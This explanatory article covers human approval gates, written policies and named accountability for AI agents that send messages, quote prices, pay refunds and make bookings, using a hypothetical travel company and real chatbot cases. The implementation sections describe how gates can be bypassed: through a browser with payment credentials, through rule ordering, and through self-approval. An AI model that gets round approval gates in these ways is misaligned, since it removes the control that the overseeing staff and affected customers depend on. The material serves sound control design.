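# Human approval of AI actions that affect money or customers: approval gates, written policies and named accountability

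## What are approval gates, written policies and accountable people?

An approval gate is a point at which software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Companies use gates for actions that reach customers or move money, such as sending an email, publishing text, quoting a price, paying a refund or making a booking. They can also control these actions by writing down what they allow, building limits into their software, or naming someone who must answer for the results. These measures do different jobs, and a company can easily mistake one for another.

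### Agents and their tools

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, instead describes some common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. For questions of approval, it is enough to define an AI agent more narrowly, as software that is built on an AI model and takes actions through tools.

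A language model by itself only produces text. A tool is other software that the model can call, such as a function that looks up a booking or refunds money to a card. The model writes a request specifying the tool, the customer and the amount, and the program around the model carries it out. An approval gate goes between the request and its execution, when nothing has happened yet.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), argues that AI becomes more significant when it moves from supporting action to taking it. If a model drafts a reply and an employee sends it, the employee is already a control, even if nobody planned it. Once an agent can send replies itself, that control is gone unless someone restores it. More than half of the respondents in a 2026 industry survey that Mills cites were piloting or deploying agents,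 mostly with limited scope and under human oversight.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to act. Taking away a refund tool shrinks the action-space, while requiring a person to approve each refund lowers the autonomy and leaves the action-space unchanged. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a similar distinction, giving the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can take a very capable agent and still make it consult someone before every step. If that is right, a better model is not in itself a reason to remove an approval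 gate, and removing it remains somebody's decision.

### A travel company with 400 actions a day

A hypothetical travel company uses an AI agent to deal with customers. On an ordinary day, the agent proposes 400 actions: 300 messages, 60 refunds, 30 bookings and 10 price quotes.

The approver, the person who decides on a proposed action at the gate, is whoever is on duty at the customer-service desk. If one approver reviewed all 400 actions in an eight-hour shift without breaks, each action would get 72 seconds.

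The accountable person is the head of customer operations, whom the company has named in its records. He or she must answer to the directors for the results of the agent's work, including actions he or she never saw.

The written policy fits on a page. Messages must agree with the company's published terms. The agent may refund only what the fare rules allow. It may book only after the customer has confirmed the names, dates and price, and may quote only a price the booking system shows at that moment.

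There is also one enforced rule, a limit in the payment software itself: a refund larger than the customer's original payment will not run.

### What each measure can do alone

The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's manual for federal agencies, defines policies as statements of what management expects and procedures as the actions that implement them. A policy therefore needs a person or program to act on it. With an AI agent, the policy often exists both in a staff handbook and in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The copy in the prompt influences the agent, but it is still text, and IMDA warns that safeguards at this level can be bypassed or "forgotten".

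For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits at the tool itself, which either block a call or allow it only in a certain form, such as reading a record without changing it. According to GAO, automated controls in general tend to be more reliable because they leave less room for human error. But someone must be able to state the rule exactly in advance. It is easy to write code for "No refund above the original payment", but not for "Do not mislead the customer about the cancellation terms". IMDA accepts that where fixed rules cannot capture a risk, a safeguard that itself uses a model may work better.

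An approval gate exists only if an action cannot run without the approver's decision. Suppose the travel company writes "ask a person before paying any refund" into the prompt but leaves the refund tool open. It then has a policy about approval, which the agent will probably follow most of the time, but nothing stops the refund if the agent does not ask. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA likewise advises enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible.

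Accountability, by contrast, attaches to a person rather than to a step in the workflow. In a case that IMDA describes, the accounting firm PwC built an agent system in Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. Subject specialists review and approve the text before anyone relies on it. A separate "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for suitable human oversight, so the owner is responsible for making sure that competent people check the drafts. In some industries, rules determine who must be named. In UK finance, for example, the Senior Managers Regime attaches responsibilities to named individuals.

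The travel company could have any of the four without the other three:

- With only a written policy, the agent has instructions about fare rules and an open refund tool. If it misreads a rule, the money goes out.
- With only a gate, every refund waits for the desk, but nobody has told the desk what a proper refund is. The morning shift approves what the evening shift rejects.
- With only an accountable person, the head of customer operations answers for the 60 daily refunds and may first hear about a bad week from the monthly accounts.
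- With only an enforced rule, no refund exceeds the original payment. A full refund on a non-refundable ticket passes the rule every time.

### Maker-checker and the separation of duties

Banks used approval gates long before they had AI agents. In a practice called maker-checker, one person prepares a transaction and another must release it. This applies a broader principle, separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. GAO lists the duties to separate as authority, custody and accounting, which roughly mean deciding that money may move, holding the money and keeping the record.

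The principle is very old. Anderson (1976), in *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, mentions the division of duties among the Pharaoh's scribes and describes a more elaborate system in Rome. There, the Senate controlled revenue and spending, the censors could order payments, and officials called quaestors handled the money. Nearly all the early examples concern a ruler's or government's funds. Anderson thinks public money was the main influence, but allows that records of public money may survive more easily. Even double-entry bookkeeping, whose first evidence Anderson places in Genoa in 1340, began with stewards to the local authority before Venetian merchants took it up.

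The modern vocabulary came from auditors. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) reports that in 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" narrowly, as measures within an organisation to safeguard cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of the bookkeeping. In 1949 the Institute widened its definition of internal control to cover efficiency and adherence to management's policies, so the term included both the check on a payment and the policy behind it. Auditors resisted, partly because they worried about their legal liability, and in 1958 the profession narrowed the part of internal control for which they were primarily responsible.

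The old scheme of separation of duties fits the travel company's agent quite well. Without a gate, an agent that decides on a refund, pays it and updates the booking record has authority, custody and accounting at once, which the scheme is meant to prevent. A gate returns the authority to a person, making the agent the maker and the approver the checker.

The analogy is weaker on the maker's side. Separation of duties works against fraud partly because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and GAO names collusion as the way around it. A human maker also has a job to lose and knows that a colleague will look at the work. Nobody can discipline an agent in that sense, so more of the burden falls on the checker. Volume is also a concern because an agent does not get tired, whereas a human maker tires at about the same rate as a human checker.

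### Five roles for the human

How much of the work the person still does varies a great deal between systems. Mills describes this as a spectrum of five roles, adapted from Feng and colleagues. The names refer to the human's role, which is easy to forget with "consultant": there the AI leads and consults the person. (The executive summary of the review words that role differently, with the AI recommending and the human deciding.)

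| Human's role | Division of work | Example from Mills | A refund at the travel company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI supports on demand | Summarises product terms | An employee works out the refund and asks the agent to explain a fare rule |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products with the user's input | An employee and the agent work through the claim, each doing part of it |
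| Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | The agent works out the options and asks whether to favour cash or a voucher |
| Approver | AI acts, human signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | The agent prepares a £140 refund, which waits until an employee releases it |
| Observer | AI executes, human monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | The agent pays the refund and an employee can read about it in the log |

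Scales like this predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five levels, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

The gate most obviously belongs at the approver level, but approvals happen at other levels too. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, even an agent at the operator level may suggest actions, but it carries them out only after the user agrees. IMDA uses a four-step version of the scale. A human approves every action at the first step, significant actions (such as any payment) at the second, and only critical actions (such as a payment above a set amount) at the third.

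In Feng and colleagues' account, the agent contacts an approver only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone: a failure, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs a signature. Unlike a collaborator, who would help work out a refund before agreeing to it, an approver gets a finished proposal after the agent has discarded the alternatives. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping, or approving proposals without examining them.

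People can also have different roles for different actions by the same agent. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore whose case IMDA describes, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. So one usually has to check for a gate separately for each type of action, such as refunds or messages, rather than for the company as a whole.

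### From approver to observer

The largest change for money and customers comes at the last step of the spectrum, from approver to observer. An approver can stop a wrong refund, or correct £140 to £104, before the money leaves the company's account, while an observer finds the mistake later in the log. In GAO's terms, the company has replaced a preventive control with a detective one, and a detective control's value depends on how quickly the mistake is corrected. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first. For some actions, little correction may be possible. IMDA counts payments and sent communications among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint.

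Mills adds that consent, accountability, auditability and redress all become harder when the human is an observer, because the human now sets parameters and reviews outcomes afterwards. The observer has less control in Feng and colleagues' strict version, where the user has activity logs and an emergency switch that shuts off everything. The travel company could then stop a run of bad refunds only by stopping its messages and bookings as well. Mills's observer still has boundaries set in advance, which is better, but enforced rules must then replace some of an approver's judgement.

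Feng and colleagues give two arguments for taking the step anyway. A person can make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for them to follow, and full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where mistakes cannot reach the outside world. Neither argument applies very well to refunds, because an employee can understand a fare rule and mistakes reach customers. Another of their points is more awkward for defenders of gates. They judge that an agent that can earn revenue after a simple approval poses similar risks to one that can do so on its own. By that reasoning, an approver who releases all 60 refunds without reading them gives the travel company little more protection than an observer would.

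Customers face the same choice when their own agents spend for them, except that the same person then sets the limits, approves the purchase and bears at least some of the loss. IMDA suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. Mills expects consent in retail finance to become more continuous and conditional, with people agreeing to boundaries beforehand instead of approving each step.

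## Why should sending, publishing, quoting, refunding and booking need approval?

When an agent sends, publishes, quotes, refunds or books, somebody outside the company acts on the result. The customer buys a ticket, turns down another offer or spends the money, and after that the company cannot put things right just by editing its own records. The five actions differ in how long a mistake stays hidden and what it costs to undo. For the travel company, the differences look roughly like this:

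| Action | What it commits the company to | Who relies on it | When an error tends to show | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Standing by what it told one customer | That customer | When the customer acts on it, perhaps weeks later | A correction, if the customer reads it in time (nobody can recall the email) |
| Publishing text | Standing by what it told everyone | Readers it cannot identify | When a reader complains | Deleting the page, though copies survive |
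| Quoting a price | Possibly a sale at that price | A customer who may stop looking elsewhere | When the customer accepts, or an employee looks | Withdrawing the quote, which may start a dispute |
| Paying a refund | Money that has left the account | A customer who may spend it | Soon if it is too small, perhaps never if it is too large | Asking for the money back |
| Making a booking | Paying an airline or hotel | The customer and the supplier | On the confirmation, or on the day of travel | A cancellation fee or a dearer new booking |

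### Messages, and the Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline did not accept claims after travel. The reply included a link to another page on the same website that gave the correct policy.

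Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, and then applied for the refund. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Press accounts often attribute that phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot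 was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada's better argument was that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable, because Moffatt could have clicked the link and read the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its webpage was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The ruling is a problem for any company that relies on a written policy alone, because Air Canada lost despite having published a correct one.

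The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what Rivers calculated the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision is a fairly weak precedent. Rivers decided it on written submissions, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might do better with a contractual defence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a payments trade press article, overstates the ruling by treating it as having established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements.

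Regulators have since taken much the same view, though. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In the United States, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has told firms to develop procedures for agents that may go beyond what the user intended.

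None of this obviously requires an approval gate. The CMA wants "a human in the loop", but in its examples someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges, and the business then corrects its prompts and workflows. A company could do that without holding any message before it goes out. The argument for a gate comes from liability, because a regular review may prevent further wrong answers about bereavement fares, but the company still has to answer for those that customers have already received.

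### Publishing, and a policy that did not exist

In April 2025 a developer contacted Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, and got a reply from its support bot, Sam. The reply cited a new policy limiting each subscription to one device, but Cursor had no such policy. According to PYMNTS, the false policy was circulating on Hacker News and Reddit before Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that the bot was wrong and customers could use the product on several machines.

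Cursor's bot sent its answer to one customer, and other people made it public. Any customer can copy a reply, so a company cannot fully separate messages from publications by channel. The content seems a better guide. "Your flight leaves at 9:40" concerns one passenger, whereas "we no longer refund cancelled flights" is a claim about every customer's rights, even in a private email. If the travel company cannot have someone approve all 300 of its daily messages, it could start with those that state a general rule.

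Deliberate publication is easier to gate. An agent running a marketing campaign might produce a few texts a week, and one review protects everyone who reads them. The reviewer can check that advertised prices include all unavoidable charges, price reductions are genuine and paid endorsements are labelled, as the CMA expects. The CMA also singles out public-facing statements for checking. Mistakes in an advertisement are harder to correct than mistakes in an email, because the company usually does not know who read the advertisement.

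### Quotes, and a car dealer's chatbot

An AI agent can quote a wrong price even when the company never meant it to set prices. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes a 2026 case in which Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car after it developed faults. A text message from "Quinn" offered him $27,162.79, the amount he still owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable, that the team would consider it, and that they should "lock in today at 3:30".

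A sales representative then telephoned to withdraw the $27,162.79 offer, which had come from Quinn, a chatbot. The dealer's real offer was $20,000. After CBC contacted the dealership, it agreed to pay the original amount. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the episode as a malfunction.

The sales manager gave a slightly different explanation. Quinn was only supposed to pass on offers that employees had worked out, never to negotiate, and an employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer. If so, employees were already deciding the prices, but nobody was checking the message itself. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee later spotted the problem, so someone at the dealership could evidently recognise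 the mistake, and seeing the text before Giacomelli did would have saved the dealership about $7,000. BMW Toronto has since decided that only employees will present such offers.

Customers can also talk an agent into a bad price. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* repeats an unverified Reddit post by a British shop owner whose chatbot let a customer haggle a discount up from 25% to 80%. The customer then placed an order for more than £8,000, refused to cancel and threatened to go to the small claims court.

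A company may sometimes escape a contract that it made by mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies the American rule, from a standard summary of contract law called the Restatement, to AI agents. The mistake must:

- concern a basic assumption behind the contract
- have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party
- not be a risk that this party bears
- be one that the other side knew or had reason to know about, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable

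BMW Toronto and the British shop operate under other laws, so the comparison is loose, but the last condition is helpful. Jalopnik also mentions another dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and there the user surely knew that something was wrong. An 80% discount ought to raise some suspicion too, but an offer that happens to equal the customer's loan balance need not, and Giacomelli seems to have thought it was simply a good offer. Plausible wrong prices are therefore probably the hardest to withdraw, and an approver is also more likely to miss them.

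### Refunds and bookings

A wrong refund is often small, and a customer who receives too much has no reason to mention it. If the fare rules allow £104 and the travel company's agent pays £140, the company finds out only if someone later compares the payment with the rules. Even then, it will probably let the £36 go rather than send the customer an unwelcome email. The larger danger is that the agent repeats the error. If it misread a rule and made all 60 daily refunds £36 too high, the company would lose £2,160 a day, or almost £65,000 before a monthly review. Agents can also do damage too quickly for anyone to step in. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, erased a database and its backups in nine seconds.

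A customer who is refunded too little is likely to complain, and the company can then pay the difference. But a gate on the refund tool does not catch an agent that wrongly refuses a refund, because the agent only sends a message and never calls the tool. A company that gates payments but not refusals therefore protects its own money better than its customers' rights. The CMA's example of a refund problem involves this kind of error, with an agent that does not always take the company's extended returns policy into account when deciding who may return goods.

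Bookings involve a third party. Once the agent has booked, an airline or hotel holds the seat or room under its own terms, and the travel company cannot waive that firm's cancellation fee.

The mistake may also be one that no simple rule forbids. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all the traveller's specifications but leaving only an hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The names, dates and price are correct, so the booking would satisfy the travel company's written policy, and the passenger might discover the problem only at the airport. An experienced employee could well notice it if the approval screen shows the connection time.

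### When a customer's own agent pays

People who let their own agents spend money can also end up with the wrong flight. In the United States, who bears the loss depends largely on how the agent paid.

Regulation E contains the main rules for electronic transfers from a bank account and protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer has given an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) website defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. Goodwin reads this to mean that someone who gives an agent their banking credentials has authorised its transfers, including those that go beyond what they intended.

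Credit cards give consumers more protection. Under Regulation Z, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the consumer can still dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and commercial payments. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

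Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled, but the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group for retail banks, describes the existing consumer protection rules as having "an uncertain application" to agentic payments. It seems unclear whether software is a "person" to whom someone can give an access device, or whether that person would be the company running the software.

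The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explain that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing account details has not furnished an access device, so the resulting transfers are unauthorised. Oddly, someone tricked into giving a password to a thief may therefore have better protection than someone who gives it to an AI agent that misreads an instruction.

In autumn 2026 several large American banks added their position on third-party AI agents to their terms. Citi (2026) cautions customers against using them. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions, and makes the customer responsible for monitoring it. The customer is also responsible if the agent exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The same applies if the credentials leak from the agent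 to someone else, which is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's view that transfers made with details obtained through fraud or robbery are unauthorised. These terms do not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* similarly make the user responsible if an agent misinterprets instructions or exceeds its authority. Changes that took effect on 24 November let Wells Fargo treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The Swedish business paper Realtid reports in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo customers must keep proof of withdrawing an agent's permission and remain responsible until they have told the bank.

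These terms differ less from earlier ones than the headlines suggest. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated transactions by a customer's human delegates as authorised, even those the customer "did not want or intend". Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that bank terms do not automatically override federal consumer law. The banks may be acting largely as a precaution. TechRadar's October article *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* describes banks finding agents that seemed to do more than customers had asked, but notes that the reports did not establish any financial losses.

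American Express, by contrast, announced protection against agents' mistakes in April 2026, and in November Kiplinger described it as the only credit card provider offering any. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still describes the protection as something for the future and sets fairly narrow terms. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a statement, authenticated by the cardholder, of what the cardholder wants to buy. The purchase must differ from that statement, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel.

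So the protection depends on an approval, although the cardholder approves an intention rather than a particular purchase. A cardholder who approved the exact flight would presumably have no claim under these terms if it turned out to be a bad choice, since the agent would have bought what the cardholder approved.

The consumer could also try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin thinks the law is least clear here, and that the answer will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that some researchers think nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses $10,000 in a botched currency conversion. Google's payment protocol can show how an agent spent someone's money, but Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly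 how your agent spends your money* that it does not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

Goodwin suggests that agent providers add a pause for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. It says that asking users to review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk further but make the product less attractive. For people whose provider offers no such pause, Kiplinger passes on the cruder precaution of giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. The balance enforces a spending limit even if the agent misunderstands the request.

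### The case against approval

The most immediate objection to approval is delay. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November and Moffatt flew on the 12th, so an accurate answer held overnight for approval would have been nearly useless. If the travel company had one approver working one eight-hour shift, customers who wrote in the evening would wait until morning. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule doesn't cover approvals, but the employees who take these conversations may also have to approve the AI's actions.

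Approval also adds to staff costs. At 72 seconds each, the travel company's 300 messages would take six hours of an approver's day, and its refunds, bookings and quotes another two hours together. Most of the messages are probably harmless, so a company that adopted an agent to save labour could reasonably object to spending three-quarters of a shift on reading them.

But companies can save a lot of time without removing the person. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes. The adviser now types a prompt instead, but an employee still decides that the customer should have the code. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) attributes a 64% fall in case handling time to the company's AI tools.

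The last objection is that employees make mistakes too. An employee's miscommunication caused the BMW offer. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chat. The representative quoted a fare of about $380, and there is no evidence that they mentioned that customers could not claim it afterwards. These cases do not show how often human staff give wrong answers, so they cannot establish that AI agents do worse.

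Even the tribunal's decision contains two arithmetic errors. Moffatt calculated that the tickets had cost $880.36 more than two bereavement fares at $380 each. Rivers changed this to $870.36, but Moffatt was right. The two ticket prices in the decision, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 that Rivers used. Rivers made another $10 error when adding taxes and charges to the outbound bereavement fare. By the decision's own method, the damages should have been $670.88, which is $20 more than Moffatt was awarded, even though Rivers had checked the figures carefully.

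People make mistakes, which is a good reason not to expect too much from an approver, but a weaker reason to let the agent act alone. An employee who misunderstands the fare rules will misinform the customers on their shifts, and a colleague may overhear and correct the mistake. An agent with the same misunderstanding could repeat it to every customer who asks until someone at the company finds out.

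## How does an approval gate work, step by step?

A customer in Chicago paid the travel company $720 for a flight and has cancelled it. Under the fare rules, she gets her money back minus an $80 fee, so the agent should refund $640. Employees on the customer-service desk may approve refunds of up to $500, and the duty manager must approve larger ones.

### From proposal to payment

The agent reads the customer's message, looks up her booking and the fare rules, and writes a request to the refund tool with the booking number, the card and the amount. The gate holds this request before the tool runs.

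OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes how an approval gate works. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the pending requests with a saved copy of the agent's state. The program of the company using the agent approves or rejects each request, and the agent continues from the saved state. The company can store that state in a database, so nothing has to keep running while a request waits for a manager's decision.

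The platform can pause an action, but the company has to provide a person to decide whether to approve it. In OpenAI's sample code for cancelling a customer's order, one line prints "Approval required" and the next line approves the request. That is fine in a demonstration, but a developer who copied the code unchanged would have a gate that approves every request.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate as three checks in a fixed order. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and whatever remains goes to a person. At the travel company, the software would block a refund of more than $720 on this booking and might let a $15 refund through. The $640 refund matches neither rule, so it waits for a person to review it.

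The order in which software checks its rules can determine whether a person reviews an action. Suppose the company writes one rule that allows all refunds and another that requires a person's approval for refunds above $500. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks ask rules before allow rules, and under that order the $640 refund would wait for approval. Docker's agent software checks allow rules first, and an ask rule does not override a matching allow rule. Under that order, the software would pay the refund without asking anyone.

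Platforms also differ in how they treat tools that no rule mentions. With LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, the developer lists the tools that should pause, so a new voucher tool that nobody had listed would presumably run. Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers agents that Anthropic hosts, tools from outside servers wait for approval by default, so a tool added to such a server later cannot run unnoticed. IMDA would deny any new kind of action that has no approval policy yet.

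Anthropic's policies do not apply to custom tools, which run in the customer company's own application. The travel company's refund tool would probably be a custom tool, so even if a developer set every policy to "always ask", refunds could still go out without approval unless the application had its own gate.

The request for $640 now goes to the duty manager. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. Likewise, an employee who may not pay $640 should not be able to approve the agent's payment of that amount. The company should also prevent anyone from approving a refund they asked the agent for. In Cloudflare's example of an expense approval, the approver's name is simply part of the reply, so the company's program still has to verify who sent it.

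If the duty manager approves, the software records the decision and runs the payment. It should also record whether the payment went through, because the card company may decline an approved refund.

The payment must run only once. LangChain warns that if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools twice. The travel company's enforced rule would not stop a second $640 refund, because it compares each refund separately with the original $720 payment. To stop it, the payment software would have to add up all the refunds on a booking or refuse to accept the same approval twice.

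### Binding the approval to one action

An approval has to cover the exact payee and amount, and the exact text of any message. Otherwise, after the duty manager approves a payment, the agent could reread the conversation, decide that the customer prefers another card, and change the card number, resulting in a payment the manager never agreed to.

Software can enforce this with a hash, a short string calculated from the request's contents that changes if even one character of them does. The gate calculates the hash when the duty manager approves the request and again just before the payment. If the two strings differ, the approval is void and the agent must ask again.

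Each decision also has to reach the right request. LangChain's default mode takes a list of decisions in the same order as the requests. If the duty manager rejects the $640 refund and approves one for $90, but the program sends the decisions in the wrong order, the $640 refund goes out. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode that gives each request its own identifier.

A rejection can also fail. LangChain lets developers attach a condition so that a tool pauses only in some cases, but the software tests the condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs whatever the person answered. Suppose the travel company requires approval only after the day's refunds have passed $5,000. The agent proposes the $640 refund at 11:50 pm, and the duty manager rejects it at 12:10 am. The daily total went back to zero at midnight, so the refund goes out anyway.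 The condition should depend only on things that stay the same, such as the amount in the request.

Approvals should expire because the facts behind them can change. If the duty manager approves a refund on Friday, the customer may have got her money back through her bank by Monday. Cloudflare's example waits seven days for an answer, while Anthropic's hosted agents wait indefinitely. These settings control how long a request stays open, so the company needs a separate limit on how long an approval stays valid. For requests that may wait a long time, OpenAI suggests storing a version marker for the agent, since its model, prompt or tools may change in the meantime. The marker is meant to avoid software errors, but it would also show which version of the agent made the proposal.

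Some platforms let one approval cover future actions. One response that Anthropic describes to developers, "approve and remember", creates a rule so that matching requests skip the question next time. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, keeps permission to edit files for one session but can remember permission for a command permanently. It asks again if a later command looks like an approved one but has something suspicious added. Remembering may be reasonable for a harmless command that a programmer runs 50 times a day. For refunds, it would let the approval of one customer's $640 refund cover matching refunds to other customers.

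### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A gate on the refund tool controls only that tool. If the agent can use a browser and has the password for the payment provider's website, it can pay the refund there. IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. It could bypass the gate without malice if it treated the waiting refund as an obstacle to finishing its task.

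The software behind the gate should therefore hold the payment key, so that the agent can only submit requests. For a similar reason, OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action. OpenAI's checks on incoming text run only for the first agent in a chain, and its checks on final output run only for the agent that produces it. If the travel company's main agent handed refunds to another agent, those checks could miss the refund. The agent should also be unable to approve its own requests, which it might do if approval links arrived in an inbox it can read.

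IMDA describes a strict version of this at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside a protected area of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers. Every action goes through that hardware, which blocks anything outside the director's limits.

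The agent holds no bank details, so someone who tricked it could not steal them from it. But the transfer limit is base salary plus a margin, so an overpayment smaller than the margin would pass that check.

### When nobody answers

If the duty manager is ill and has no deputy, the $640 should stay where it is. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable, and OpenAI gives the same advice for agents that do cybersecurity work. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* applies the same default when a developer forgets to provide a way of handling approval requests, so those requests fail.

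The argument for refusing is that a late refund is easier to put right than a wrong one. The customer can have her $640 tomorrow, but the company may never recover money sent to the wrong card. The argument is weaker for some of the company's other actions, because a fare may rise overnight while a booking waits, and a passenger needs to hear about a cancelled flight before leaving for the airport. Refusing by default is probably still right for those actions, but the software should contact a second approver before the time runs out.

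The agent also needs the reason the refund did not run. If it cannot distinguish a request nobody answered from one the duty manager refused, it may wrongly tell the customer that she is not entitled to a refund.

### What the approver should see

IMDA recommends short, clear requests in place of long logs or raw data, with useful extras such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. OpenAI's advice for cybersecurity agents is to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. For the Chicago refund, the screen might look like this:

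| Item | What the duty manager sees | Where it comes from |
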